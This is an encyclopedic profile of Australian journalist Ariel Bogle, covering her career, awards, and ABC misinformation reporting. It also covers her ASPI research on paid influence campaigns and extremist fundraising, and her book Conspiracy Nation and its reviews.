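# Ariel Bogle: the career and reporting of an Australian technology journalist

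## Who is Ariel Bogle, and how did her career develop?

Ariel Bogle is an Australian journalist who writes about technology, law and the internet. She is an investigations reporter at Guardian Australia, the Australian edition of the British newspaper The Guardian, and wrote the book *Conspiracy Nation* with the journalist Cam Wilson. She previously reported on technology for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the publicly funded national broadcaster. According to the Newcastle Writers Festival's profile *Ariel Bogle*, she has worked in Australian and American media for more than ten years, and her work has appeared in outlets including The New York Times, The Atlantic, the Australian Financial Review and Slate.

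Most of her prizes come from the Walkley Awards and the Australian IT Journalism Awards. The Walkleys, run by the Walkley Foundation, are Australia's leading national journalism prizes. The IT Journalism Awards, nicknamed the Lizzies, go every year to people and outlets that cover technology.

Much of Bogle's reporting is about false information online. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive. For example, a seller who promotes a cure he knows is useless is spreading disinformation, while an uncle who forwards the same claim to his family because he thinks it might help is spreading misinformation. Because the same post can be either, a reporter who has only the post often cannot tell which it is. Bogle does not always keep the terms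 apart in conversation. She told the media scholar Hart Cohen in 2021, in *CLICK-SICK*, that anti-vaccination campaigning is an industry that runs on misinformation, and then said that its members make money from their disinformation. A platform is an online service, such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok, that carries and ranks what its users post.

### Law, a book publisher and Future Tense

Bogle gave the fullest account of her career path in a 2026 interview with the Kennedy Foundation, which runs Australia's Kennedy Awards for journalism. She took a law degree, focusing on how technology was changing people's understanding of law and culture. After university she moved to the United States and worked for a book publisher, but found the pace "a little too slow" and began looking for a way into journalism. She did not name the university or the publisher, and her professional profiles omit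 both.

One of Bogle's first American jobs in journalism was at Future Tense, where she started writing about technology, policy and culture. *Torie Bosch*, New America's profile of the project's editor, describes Future Tense as a joint venture of New America, a Washington think tank, with the online magazine Slate and Arizona State University. Bogle seems to have held more than one post there. *Researcher for Slate's technology section, Future Tense*, from the Californian radio station KCRW, calls her a researcher, while *Ariel Bogle*, the World Economic Forum's profile, lists her as an associate editor. She was probably promoted from the first post to the second, but neither source dates the job.

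Future Tense suited someone with her degree because it treated new technology as a matter of public policy, which is close to what she had studied. It also gave her a way into journalism without going through a newspaper's general newsroom.

### Back in Australia

Her next known employer was Mashable, an American news site about digital culture. Brandknew's profile *Ariel Bogle* lists her as an associate editor with Mashable in Australia, after Future Tense. She presumably joined after 5 June 2014, when Mashable (2014) announced its expansion into Australia and hired Jenni Ryall as its Australia editor. In 2016 Bogle won the Lizzie for Best New Journalist. She had already worked as an editor in Washington, so "new" must mean new to Australian technology reporting.

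She was also technology editor of The Conversation, a website on which academics write for general readers. The only source for this is the biographical note to the interview with Cohen, published in 2021, which gives no dates for the job. She must have started it before the note was published, but it is unclear whether she held it before or after working at Mashable.

The date she joined the ABC is also uncertain. She told Cohen that before 2020 she had covered misinformation there mainly as a political subject, around the 2019 election, and that she wrote her first story about COVID-19 misinformation in January 2020. Later that year, she and three colleagues made "Click-Sick", a three-part radio series on health misinformation.

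Bogle then left daily journalism for policy research. Cohen, who interviewed her after a symposium in April 2021, introduces her as a "former" ABC technology reporter. She became an analyst at the International Cyber Policy Centre of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), where she studied online disinformation campaigns. ASPI describes itself as an independent, non-partisan institute that the Australian government set up and partly funds. On 14 September 2021, in *Far-Right Fundraising on Telegram*, Bogle (2021) discussed her own "recent report for ASPI". This shows that she did research for the institute in 2021, but not how long she stayed.

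### One period at the ABC or two?

The World Science Festival Brisbane's profile, *Ariel Bogle*, describes her as a current ABC technology reporter interested in surveillance, online culture and disinformation. It also credits her with an award for a three-part radio series on health misinformation, which must be "Click-Sick". The festival therefore wrote the profile after the series had aired and won the award, in late 2020 at the earliest. According to Cohen, however, she had left the ABC by the middle of 2021.

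Whether Bogle worked at the ABC once or twice depends on when the festival's organisers wrote her profile, which is undated. If they wrote it in the few months between the prize and her departure for ASPI, she had one period at the ABC. If they wrote it in 2022 or 2023, she returned to the ABC after her time at ASPI.

It is plausible, perhaps more likely than not, that Bogle returned to the ABC, but no public source confirms it or rules it out. Hardie Grant, the publisher of her book, gives "technology reporter with the ABC" as her previous job in its profile *Ariel Bogle* and omits ASPI, as the Newcastle festival does. No other known job fills the two and a half years between her September 2021 article and her first dated appearance at the Guardian. But short biographies often leave out jobs (these two also omit Mashable and The Conversation), and a gap in the public record is weak evidence.

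She was at Guardian Australia by March 2024, though her starting date is unknown. The trade publication Mi3 called her "The Guardian's Ariel Bogle" in *2024 Australian IT Journalism Awards winners revealed* (2024), published on 26 March, a few days after that year's Lizzies ceremony. She won two prizes at the ceremony, but they may well have honoured work from the year before, and Mi3 does not identify the winning stories, so the awards do not show which employer published them. In the Kennedy Foundation interview two years later, she described herself as a member of the Guardian's investigative team.

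### Why she covers technology

Bogle told the Kennedy Foundation that she came to journalism out of interest in technology "rather than in journalism". She thought newsrooms were covering it badly. When she started, newspapers and websites kept technology reporting in its own section, but it seemed obvious to her that "technology was the story" in law, health and justice. She said she is fundamentally interested in "questions of justice and power". Technology was changing how people understood both, and she wanted to report on that change.

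She concludes from this that every reporter needs some technical literacy. Health reporters need to understand the algorithms that rate patients' risks and feed into insurance. Police reporters need to know what technology police can now use to watch people, identify targets and arm themselves. Hiring more technology reporters would not meet this need.

This position seems slightly at odds with her advice to young journalists, which is to pick a few beats and become as expert in them as they can, so that they don't walk into a room having to learn the subject from scratch. The two are compatible if a reporter can take her expertise from story to story rather than being confined by an editor to one section of the paper. Her own career has roughly followed this pattern, as she had "technology" in her title for years before taking a job with "investigations" in the title at the Guardian.

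Bogle gave this account long after she made the choices it explains, so hindsight may have tidied it, but the older evidence mostly supports it. While she was still at Future Tense, the World Economic Forum described her as working on emerging technologies and their implications for society. The Brisbane festival listed her interests at the ABC as surveillance, online culture and disinformation, with no mention of gadgets. Since she won the newcomer's prize at the Lizzies, all her recognition there has been for news or "technology issues". She has never won or been commended in the categories for product reviews, games, telecommunications or consumer technology.

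Bogle credits her career to luck, curiosity and a habit of reading everything and talking to everyone once a subject has caught her interest. She is unsure whether journalism is still a viable career. The job thrills her, but she also hears a "steady drumbeat of contraction" and of job losses. She says she wants "to tell bigger, better stories".

### Awards

Bogle won four Australian IT Journalism Awards, known as the Lizzies, and received two high commendations between 2016 and 2025, according to the organisers' record, *Past Winners & Livestream*. The record lists categories and people but not stories, so the work behind each award is unknown.

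| Year | Award | Category | Work | Individual or shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Lizzies | Best New Journalist | Not stated | Individual |
| 2019 | Lizzies | Best News Journalist | Not stated | Individual |
| 2020 | Lizzies | Best News Journalist (high commendation) | Not stated | Individual |
| 2024 | Lizzies | Best News Journalist | Not stated | Individual |
| 2024 | Lizzies | Best Technology Issues Journalist | Not stated | Individual |
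| 2024 | Walkley Awards | Digital media: innovation journalism | "Leaving Gaza" | Shared (Guardian Australia team) |
| 2025 | Lizzies | Best Technology Issues Journalist (high commendation) | Not stated | Individual |
| 2025 | Kennedy Awards | Outstanding Digital Innovation | "Leaving Gaza" | Shared (Guardian team) |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | "Click-Sick" | Unknown |

Bogle's best year at the Lizzies was 2024, when she finished ahead of David Swan, technology editor of The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age, in the technology issues category. Swan won the Gold Lizzie for best journalist the same evening. In 2025 he won the technology issues category and Bogle received a commendation. She does not appear in the lists for 2021, 2022 or 2023, which is consistent with time away from newsrooms. Her absence does not help answer the ABC question, though, because she is also missing from the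 lists for 2017, 2018 and 2026, the year Guardian Australia won Best Title.

Recent profiles of Bogle, including those from Hardie Grant and the Newcastle festival, say that she "has won a Walkley Award" but don't identify it. It is almost certainly her share of the 2024 team prize for "Leaving Gaza", an interactive feature about two friends and the messages they exchanged during the war. No other Walkley is listed under her name. Mediaweek's list of the 2024 winners credits only the "Guardian Australia team", but the Kennedy Foundation names Bogle as a member of the team behind the feature. She told the foundation that she and Rafqa Touma began work on the story together, and that they relied on translators and on two colleagues in design and development, Nick Evershed and Andy Ball.

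The award for "Click-Sick" is harder to identify. The World Science Festival Brisbane mentions it without naming the prize or the year. It does not seem to have been a Lizzie, since the organisers' lists for 2020 and 2021 have no audio category and the series does not appear in any later year. Bogle made it with the producers Jane Lee and Carl Smith and the presenter Natasha Mitchell, so she may well have shared this prize too.

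## How did she investigate disinformation at the ABC and in policy research?

During the 2019 federal election, Bogle joined an ABC project that, as she later told Cohen, tried to track online political advertising and get into its "black box". Everyone watching television sees the same advertisement, including rival parties and reporters, but online an advertiser can pay to show one message to young renters and another to retirees, and neither group sees the other's. Reporters can collect the advertisements shown to them or to people willing to share theirs, but they can't easily see the rest or find out why a platform showed an advertisement to one person and not another. Bogle mentioned the project in only one sentence and did not say how the team gathered its material or what it found, so it is hard to judge how much they learned.

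### "Click-Sick"

"Click-Sick" grew out of a year of reporting on COVID-19. In January 2020, people were already claiming that Bill Gates had been involved in creating the virus, and a Facebook post claimed there were traces of it at certain Sydney train stations. The post named suburbs with large Chinese populations, and Bogle noticed the racist undertone.

She and her colleagues set up an online form for the public to report misinformation. People sent in emails, YouTube videos, Facebook posts and even pamphlets they had seen in the street. The team looked for trends and tried to supply the correct information. Many people also used the form to describe how the claims were affecting their families. In one example Bogle gave, a father's emails suggested that he thought COVID wasn't real, and this was straining his relationship with his daughter.

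Later in the year Bogle and her three colleagues sifted through hundreds of these submissions and settled on three themes, one for each episode. She said they could have made dozens, but these seemed to be the main trends of the year.

A form like this is useful for finding material that no search of public posts would find, such as a family's emails, but it is a poor guide to how common a claim is. People who believed a claim had little reason to report it, and the only people who reported were those who had come across an ABC form. The three themes are therefore the main trends in what the ABC's audience sent in, and may not match what Australians as a whole were seeing.

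The first episode was about "just-in-case" sharing, in which people pass on a health tip they aren't sure of because it might keep someone safe. It focused on Srihari, whose family, from Kerala in southern India, was stranded in Australia and came across false claims about vitamin D. He worried about his parents. Older Malayalam speakers in his community had gone straight from getting a phone to relying on YouTube and WhatsApp for information about COVID, and might not realise that anyone can pose as an expert on them. Bogle explained that platforms "flatten everything", so a person with no training can look as authoritative as a doctor if they have a nice camera and a nice backdrop. Her team raised the videos in the episode with YouTube, and she believed the company had removed some of them.

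For the second episode, on the political uses of illness, the team went back to Kathrin, who had sent examples through the form. On the phone they learned that she had grown up in East Germany. This reminded Bogle of an article by Douglas Selvage, who had studied Soviet-era archives on a disinformation campaign. In that campaign, the KGB, the Soviet security service, and its East German allies spread the story that the United States had created HIV at Fort Detrick, a US army laboratory. In 2020 people spread rumours that COVID came from Fort Detrick, as well as rumours that it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

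The parallel fits Fort Detrick better than Wuhan. Bogle was fair to call the Wuhan theory "a conjecture", but she also grouped it with the conspiracies and rumours. Some intelligence agencies have since treated a laboratory accident as a serious possibility.

Bogle also used the example of HIV to show why conspiracy theories take hold in communities that doctors and governments have mistreated. She said these communities' suspicion of institutional power is often "not entirely irrational".

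The third episode was about wellness influencers, who build online followings by giving health and lifestyle advice. The producers found its main character, Jade, through a Reddit forum rather than through the form. People in the forum both supported and criticised an influencer known as Sarah's Day. Jade had followed the influencer until, in Bogle's words, "it just went too far one day", and had then joined the critics.

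Bogle thinks influencers like this are persuasive because they tell stories. A government briefing might advise against masks one day and for them the next, with no story to connect the two. An influencer can describe how she beat an illness with supplements and exercise, and she often looks great. Because she has no medical qualification, she also has a reason to portray mainstream medicine as the villain. But Bogle doesn't see the followers as passive, since many of them scold influencers who give bad advice or break pandemic rules. She considers this a form of regulation.

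### Who she blamed

Cohen asked whether all this belonged to a "post-truth" age. Bogle said she understood the sentiment but wasn't sure the present was distinctive in that way. She was more willing to criticise the news media, because outlets want to be first, while science is slow and never completely certain. For example, people either rejected masks or treated them as a guarantee of safety, and reporters struggled to explain that masks were neither useless nor a guarantee. She added that some outlets had chosen to make money from sensational reporting well before the pandemic.

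She thought it "would make sense" that political leaders and the media had done the most to confuse people. In her view, there would always have been some disinformation, but people could have sorted through it more easily if leaders they trusted had not politicised the disease. This was her judgement, and she cited no measurements. It is also a little at odds with the series, much of which is about families, forwarded tips and influencers. The most likely reason is the form, since people were reporting what had reached them and could not see who had started it.

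Bogle also criticised platforms, saying it was widely known that they neglect languages outside their priority markets, so a false video in Malayalam may stay up longer than the same video in English. She thought Australia still had to examine whether its governments had given migrant communities accurate and timely information in their own languages.

The spread of QAnon surprised Bogle more than anything else in 2020. This American conspiracy theory claims that Donald Trump is fighting a secret cabal of child abusers. Researchers had told her that it was unusually good at absorbing other theories, including old ones about the assassination of President Kennedy and new ones about vaccines. She watched it spread into Australian anti-vaccination and anti-lockdown groups and into the wellness world, and she named the celebrity chef Pete Evans as the prime example in wellness.

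She wanted more accountability for people who set themselves up as health experts, but she found it hard to see how a regulator could do this without overreaching, because people have a right to decide what works for their own health. In her view, these self-appointed experts cross the line when they sell something or give dangerous advice. She was firmer about platforms, and thought it "crazy" that Instagram had waited until 2021 to remove Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the anti-vaccination campaigner who later became US health secretary. Her deeper objection to wellness influencers is that they treat health as a private achievement, which implies that anyone who falls ill must have failed to eat or exercise properly. She preferred the older idea, from women's movements and the Black Panthers, of health as a collective effort.

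### Four papers for ASPI

"Click-Sick" mostly followed people affected by false claims. At ASPI, Bogle studied the people who produce and pay for online propaganda. The *Ariel Bogle* page on APO, an Australian online library of policy research, lists four papers under her name, all of which ASPI published in 2021.

Bogle wrote only one of the four papers alone, "Buying and selling extremism". ASPI researcher Albert Zhang co-wrote "Influence for hire" and "#StopXinjiang rumours" (APO, *Albert Zhang*), and Hillary Mansour also co-wrote "Influence for hire" (APO, *Hillary Mansour*). Jake Wallis, who discussed "Influence for hire" with Bogle on ASPI's podcast *Policy, Guns and Money*, probably co-wrote it too. It is unclear which parts of the joint papers Bogle wrote.

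In influence for hire, commercial operators manipulate online opinion for paying clients. A government might, for instance, hire a marketing firm to praise a policy or attack a critic through hundreds of fake accounts. To readers, the accounts look like a crowd of ordinary people. Tan (2022) points out in *Influence-for-Hire* that using a middleman helps hide the client's motives and makes such operations available to more people.

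ASPI's researchers found this trade while studying Chinese state campaigns. According to The Strategist's *Influence for hire* (2021), a summary on ASPI's site, some accounts in those campaigns had earlier advertised Indonesian IT support, and some Russian and Bangladeshi accounts had abruptly switched to Chinese, which suggested that somebody was selling or renting them out. The paper examined the trade through case studies in the Philippines, Indonesia, Taiwan and Australia. In the Indonesian case, Coda Story reports, a hired campaign flooded Twitter in November 2020 with a hashtag meaning "What's up with the BBC". For Taiwan and Australia, Taiwan News reports, the researchers worked with the Taiwanese civic group Doublethink Lab to examine two Chinese-language content farms, Au123.com and Qiqis.org. A content farm produces cheap articles or videos in bulk to draw traffic and revenue.

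The paper's main figures come from the Oxford Internet Institute, which counted nine cases of states working with such firms in 2016–17, 21 in 2017–18 and 48 in 2019–20. The trade probably grew, but more researchers were also looking for it by then, so the true rise may be smaller. The paper also covered the 2019 election, whose advertising Bogle had tried to track at the ABC. That year, scammers in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia steered Australian Facebook users to content farms. They did it for money and apparently had no political client, so this was not strictly influence for hire.

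The authors recommended that governments and technology companies work together, perhaps through a regional centre for "democratic resilience", and that the centre help content-farm workers find more productive work. But according to the paper's own evidence, some governments in the region hire content farms to influence their own citizens. Those governments would have little reason to help close the farms down.

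In *Buying and Selling Extremism*, Bogle examined nine Australian channels on the messaging app Telegram that shared right-wing extremist material. Between 1 January and 15 July 2021, the channels used at least 22 funding platforms and tools to raise money. Telegram took no payments itself, but the channels used it to direct followers to fundraising elsewhere. A channel would send followers to a YouTube livestream, tell them to tip through another service called Entropy, and link back to Telegram from the video. Bogle explained in an article she wrote about the research that the tips could continue even if YouTube cut off the channel's advertising income.

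She found that fundraising was moving away from membership dues and towards individual personalities, who asked for support much as wellness influencers do. Crikey, an Australian news site, suggested that people might therefore start making extremist material for the income rather than from conviction. Bogle saw cryptocurrency wallets holding thousands of dollars and gifts of up to US$50 for a question on a livestream, but the services were too opaque for her to add up a total. Nine channels are also too few to show how the Australian far right as a whole funds itself, and she called the result a "preliminary map".

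Most of the funding services banned hate speech but enforced the ban unevenly, and removal did not always work. Bogle told The Canberra Times that the donation site Buy Me a Coffee had repeatedly taken down appeals for the legal costs of the neo-Nazi leader Thomas Sewell, but that his supporters kept posting new ones. *Buying and selling extremism* (2021) therefore recommends more than removal. Bogle asked the authorities to examine whether laws against terrorist financing cover these services, and whether laws that stop criminals profiting from their notoriety could apply. She also wanted the companies to be more open and hate crimes to be better monitored. As in the interview with Cohen, she worried about overreach, and warned that "innocent people get caught up" in takedowns.

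In another 2021 analysis, which Crikey reported, she and Zhang studied 14 Telegram channels involved in organising the anti-lockdown protests of 24 July. They concluded that the Australian groups were homegrown but influenced from abroad.

The last two papers concern Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where researchers and foreign governments accuse the authorities of detaining Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, on a mass scale. China denies the abuses. For "#StopXinjiang rumours", Twitter gave ASPI early access to data on two networks of accounts that it had removed and linked to the Chinese state. The Strategist's *#StopXinjiangRumors* (2021) describes accounts that had once posted pornography and Korean soap operas and now shared videos of Uyghurs saying they were content. The researchers combined Twitter's data with Chinese procurement documents and connected some of the accounts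 to a company that the Xinjiang regional government had hired to spread propaganda abroad. Twitter used this connection when it attributed one of the networks to the state.

This is strong evidence that a regional government paid for propaganda. The ASPI team was more tentative about the larger system. They thought some of the overlap between fake accounts, diplomats and influencers might be opportunistic, and that officials might be running campaigns to prove their loyalty rather than to persuade anyone. If so, the size of a campaign is a poor measure of its effect. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *One Topic, Two Networks* examined the same two networks and also found accounts promoting the party's version of events in Xinjiang. This second analysis is useful, though both teams relied on Twitter to identify the accounts. ASPI's main policy recommendation was that governments, companies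 and researchers form more partnerships of this kind.

ASPI's *Borrowing Mouths to Speak on Xinjiang* (2021) takes its title from a former editor of the state newspaper China Daily, who used the phrase for getting foreign friends to carry China's message. The researchers analysed hundreds of YouTube videos of foreign influencers' trips to Xinjiang and looked at three cases in depth. They found that state bodies had helped some influencers make their videos and had promoted the work of others. According to their count, quoted in Techdirt's *How China Uses Western Influencers As Pawns In Its Propaganda War*, 156 state-controlled accounts published at least 546 items of this kind on American platforms between January 2020 and August 2021.

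Some influencers were not following a script. The Strategist's *China is using Western social media influencers to spread its Xinjiang narrative* recounts how a vlogger from Singapore, filming from his plane as it came in to land at Urumqi, accidentally recorded seven detention facilities in a 15-minute video. A visitor who honestly believes what he says is also not spreading disinformation, even if the officials who promote his video are. This makes it hard to carry out the paper's recommendation that platforms identify accounts with links to states and content that states directly helped to make. The paper conceded that this would not be easy.

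### Who paid for the research?

Governments and companies fund ASPI, but the available figures mostly cover its cyber centre or broad projects, so they don't show who paid for each paper. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2020) gave the centre A$165,000 for 2020–21 to support research on foreign interference and false information in South-East Asia and the South Pacific. "Influence for hire" came out six weeks after the grant ended and fits the grant's description well, so the money may have helped pay for it.

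The Xinjiang papers are more contentious. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper and therefore a party to the dispute, cites a funding entry of A$985,140 from the US State Department for projects at the centre, including "Xinjiang human rights". This suggests that the United States funded Xinjiang research where Bogle worked, but not that it funded her two papers.

Australian critics made a broader case against ASPI. Declassified Australia's *Australia Captured* (2021) argued that ASPI had abandoned its founding purpose of offering diverse views and now promoted a militaristic response to regional tensions. Pearls and Irritations' *Agents of foreign influence. What about the Australian Strategic Policy Institute?* reported that US government funding had risen 367% in a year, to about A$1.37 million. The same website's *Follow the money* listed payments to the cyber centre from Google, Microsoft,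 Twitter, Amazon and Facebook totalling just over A$600,000.

ASPI's funding from technology companies matters for Bogle's papers because they assess some of the same companies. ASPI's summary of "#StopXinjiang rumours" praises Twitter, which supplied the data and had given the centre A$147,319 in 2019–20. But "Influence for hire" places much of the responsibility for covert manipulation on social media companies, which would be unlikely in a paper written to please them. The charge that American money pushed ASPI towards hostility to China hardly applies to "Buying and selling extremism", which is about Australians.

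ASPI answers its critics by saying that it is independent and non-partisan. Its website had credited the State Department with funding a later report on foreign influencers, which Bogle did not write. An ASPI official told Radio Free Asia, for *Did the US fund an Aussie report on pro-China social media influencers?*, that the credit was an error and the report had no outside funding. Radio Free Asia, itself funded by the US government, rated the critics' claim misleading. According to ASPI's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2025), its largest backer is Australia's Department of Defence, whose core funding makes up 33% of revenue. Overseas governments provide 14% and defence companies 3.6%.

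## What does her book Conspiracy Nation argue, and how was it received?

*Conspiracy Nation*, which Bogle wrote with Crikey associate editor Cam Wilson, covers both people who come to believe false stories and people who profit from them. She had mostly studied the two groups separately, the first in work such as "Click-Sick" and the second in work such as her research on extremist fundraising. Ultimo Press, part of Hardie Grant, published the 320-page book on 29 July 2025, according to the bookseller Readings' page, *Conspiracy Nation* (2025).

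Bogle and Wilson had covered many of the same people for years. In *Australia's Conspiracy Problem*, an interview with the magazine Kill Your Darlings, they said that they chose their themes and listed the events and interviews they wanted before they started. They then divided the work and edited each other's drafts. They went to rallies and interviewed believers, believers' families and a magistrate who had dealt with a believer in court. Wilson attended the inquest into the Wieambilla shootings. He also went undercover at a wellness retreat near Byron Bay, for which the celebrity chef Pete Evans charged A$2,750 a place.

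These methods can show how someone came to believe something and how that belief harmed the people around them, but not how many Australians share it.

The book's opening pages, available from The Wheeler Centre (*Conspiracy Nation*, 2025), describe a rally in Sydney in May 2023 where marchers carry Russian flags and warn of microchips in vaccines. The book examines what these anxieties "could tell us about living in Australia today". It defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of events that centres on a secret arrangement by a small, powerful group to take control, violate people's rights and undermine the common good. By this definition a conspiracy theory can be true, and an accurate account of Watergate would qualify.

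### Australian stories and American imports

Bogle and Wilson argue that Australians have made their own conspiracy theories for decades. Their main example is Port Arthur in Tasmania, where a gunman killed 35 people in 1996. Australia then brought in strict gun laws, and some people came to believe that the massacre was a "false flag", an attack that a government had staged to take away Australians' guns.

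Joe Vialls, a writer from Perth, helped make this theory popular. In 1999 he published a booklet that exonerated the gunman, Martin Bryant, and blamed shadowy state actors. In *Pilled to the gills*, a review for the literary magazine Overland, Tan (2026) notes that the book's authors interviewed the friend who had helped Vialls get online. Online, he could reach readers abroad without persuading an editor.

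The authors call the theory "the canary in the coal mine for modern conspiracy theories", and the dates support them. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, compares it with the American broadcaster Alex Jones's claim that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. Vialls published his booklet 13 years before that shooting, which took place in 2012. The Australian theory was therefore early, but it did not necessarily influence later ones.

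The theory has also lasted. The book calls Port Arthur "the common thread" in Australian conspiracy communities, in a passage that appears in Open Forum's *Conspiracy nation* (2025), a repost of The Conversation's review. Anyone who thinks "they" lied about vaccines or elections can easily believe they lied about Port Arthur too. In 2019 Pauline Hanson, leader of the anti-immigration party One Nation, said on Sky News that she had "read a lot" about the subject, and appeared to refer to Vialls's booklet.

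The book's other major example of local origins is the Australian who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. He believed in the "great replacement", a supposed plot to replace white populations through immigration. Bogle and Wilson accuse Australian politicians and media of a "great forgetting", in which they treat him as a lone wolf radicalised elsewhere. But the theory takes its name from a book by a French activist, Renaud Camus, so the case for local origins rests on the hostility to Muslims in the Australia where the gunman grew up. It is hard to say how much that hostility contributed, because millions of other people grew up with it too.

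Two reviewers thought the book neglected foreign influence. Tan found "a studied deniability" about Australia's entanglement with the United States. She writes that the authors acknowledge many of the theories are "American imports" but treat Evans's visit to Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago resort as a biographical detail rather than a structural connection. In *Conspiracy nation*, a review for Marxist Left Review, De (2026) similarly complains that the book neglects the inspiration the Australian far right has taken from Trump's second term. That complaint seems a little unfair, because the page proofs are dated 27 May 2025, only four months after Trump returned to office. Tan's criticism is harder to answer because the connections she has in mind are much older.

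### A part in the story

Bogle and Wilson think conspiracy theories appeal to people because "they place you in the centre of an epic tale". Young (2025) takes this as the book's central idea in *The stories we tell about ourselves*, a review for the magazine Inside Story. A believer who was lonely or powerless becomes someone with secret knowledge who is fighting evil, and their suffering starts to make sense. Young adds that this is dangerous because nobody controls the story, not even the people who create it. For example, other conspiracy theorists eventually decided that Vialls, a theorist himself, was a plant.

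Wilson interviewed a woman he calls Danielle about how conspiracy theories affected her relationship. In Get Real's *The real-life impacts of conspiracy theories with Ariel Bogle and Cam Wilson*, a podcast interview, he described how her partner, "Emily", became absorbed in them during the pandemic, after a friend introduced her to online cryptocurrency communities. Emily came to believe that vaccines would kill most people, and asked Danielle to buy chickens and huge jugs of water. On a trip for Danielle's birthday, Emily climbed onto the car to get phone reception and keep up with the latest warnings. She also began making homophobic remarks to Danielle, and the couple separated.

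At Evans's retreat, Wilson found excellent food and guests who were lonely or hurt in some way. Young points out that the guests had chosen to come and already accepted much of what Evans told them. The visit is therefore better evidence of what keeps people in such a group than of what first draws them in.

### "Sovereign citizens"

Sovereign citizens deny that the law binds them. Some claim that a corporation has secretly taken over the government, others that an old error, such as the wrong seal on an Act, makes all government illegitimate. They use these arguments to fight speeding fines, taxes and debts. The authors, who prefer to call these ideas "pseudolaw", met mothers who were about to lose their homes to the bank after following internet gurus' advice.

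According to Young, pseudolaw came from the United States and reached Australia in the 2010s. Yet *Conspiracy Nation* says it "feels like the most Australian" of the theories the book examines, because its followers are obsessed with an outside body taking over an existing culture, as British colonists did in Australia. This sensibly refines the argument about local origins, since an imported theory can spread where it fits local history. It is also a looser claim, because people can find a local parallel for almost any theory.

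Young thought the chapter on pseudolaw and First Nations people was the best in the book. Indigenous Australians have good reason to distrust the state, and promoters of pseudolaw borrow the language of Indigenous sovereignty while dropping the obligations to kin and land that go with it. One interviewee warned that Indigenous people who try these arguments on police lack "the protection of whiteness".

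Wilson sympathises with people who fall for pseudolaw, because real law is just as impenetrable to most of them. One former believer, Robert Sudy, changed his mind after a magistrate patiently went through his arguments with him, and now runs a website that catalogues and debunks pseudolaw. His case is encouraging but apparently unusual, since Bogle and Wilson accept that debunking rarely changes minds.

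### Are these ideas gaining ground?

Conspiracy Nation presents good evidence that powerful people use conspiracy theories. De summarises its account of the 2016 campaign against Safe Schools, an anti-bullying programme that supported LGBTI students. Opponents portrayed the programme as a Marxist plot to turn children gay or trans, and governments gutted it even though several reviews had found it benign. Bogle gave Get Real another example, from the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous "Voice", a body to advise Parliament. She heard campaigners revive an accusation that opponents of Indigenous land rights made in the 1970s and 1980s, that the land rights movement was a cover for a communist takeover.

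It is less clear that more ordinary Australians now believe such things. According to *The Rabbit Hole of Sovereign Citizens*, a review in the Uniting Church magazine Insights, Bogle and Wilson themselves quote an American media analyst who thinks conspiracy theories are not increasing. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reports a survey in which 8–12% of people believed darker theories, such as the claim that government agents staged the Port Arthur and Christchurch massacres. This is a sizeable minority, but a single survey can't show that belief has risen.

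Local vaccination figures also need careful interpretation. In 2020 only 63.6% of two-year-olds in Byron Bay were fully vaccinated, compared with 91.4% in the rest of New South Wales. Wilson sees the town as a centre of anti-vaccine organising, but Bogle pointed out that some parents elsewhere leave children unvaccinated because they can't get to a regular doctor. The safest conclusion is that conspiracy theories have become more prominent, especially in politics, and perhaps more common.

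### Wieambilla

The main evidence in *Conspiracy Nation* that these beliefs endanger other people is the Wieambilla shootings. In December 2022 Gareth Train, his wife Stacey and his brother Nathaniel ambushed four police officers at their property in rural Queensland. They killed two of the officers, Matthew Arnold and Rachel McCrow, and a neighbour, Alan Dare, who had come to see what was happening. Police then shot the Trains dead. Gareth had written online that Port Arthur was a false flag, and the family also held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 and the law.

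Bogle and Wilson focus heavily on Dare's widow, Kerry, who felt that police and the media had turned her husband's death into a tale of heroism and martyrdom and left no room for her own grief.

Mental illness is also part of the explanation for the murders. Before the coroner had reported, Wilson told Get Real that experts at the inquest described Gareth as having delusions that spread to the other two. A forensic psychologist testified that mental health care much earlier in Gareth's life might have prevented the attack. On this evidence, conspiracy theories may have shaped the content of the Trains' delusions, including whom they saw as enemies, without causing the illness.

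Tan sees a pattern in the violence. In August 2025, weeks after the book came out, the sovereign citizen Dezi Freeman shot and killed two police officers in rural Victoria, and police killed him seven months later. The similarity is alarming, but if the survey is even roughly right, very few people who hold such beliefs kill anyone.

The online reaction to Freeman's death supports the book's claim about Port Arthur more directly. GNET found people calling his case "Wieambilla psyop part 2" and demanding investigations of Port Arthur, the Trains and the December 2025 shooting at Bondi Beach. Tan writes that AI-generated deepfakes of the Bondi gunmen spread within days of that attack, along with claims that it was staged.

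### Platforms and other causes

Bogle and Wilson hold platforms responsible mainly for helping conspiracy theories spread. Believers can now easily find material and each other, and the pair see "something disturbing" in how social media has made fringe ideas less fringe. But they do not think the internet explains why people believe those ideas.

They put more weight on mistrust. In the Kill Your Darlings interview they cited research that links belief in conspiracy theories to perceptions of inequality and corruption, though this is a correlation and the influence could run both ways. Bogle also told Get Real about Mathew Marques, a La Trobe University academic whose studies during the pandemic found that people move in and out of these beliefs. He thinks the need for them probably fades once people feel more secure. In a case from the book that fits this view, a veteran who was a client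 of the psychologist Damien Stewart slid towards conspiracy theories while the Department of Veterans' Affairs would not recognise his injuries. His views changed after the department changed its position and paid him.

Bogle is therefore "sometimes hesitant" to recommend more internet regulation, which she compared to "twiddling the knobs". She would rather governments became more open, and mentioned her own struggles with Australia's freedom of information system. She gave Cohen a similar view in 2021. "Influence for hire" was harder on social media companies, but it dealt with paid manipulation, which, unlike a veteran's unsettled claim, platforms can act on by deleting fake accounts.

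### Does reporting on fringe ideas spread them?

Tan begins her review with what the media researcher Whitney Phillips calls the "oxygen of amplification". On this view, news coverage gives extreme ideas reach and legitimacy even when reporters debunk them. Tan presents this as a dilemma for anyone who covers the fringe, including Bogle and Wilson, and sees "no perfect position outside this exchange".

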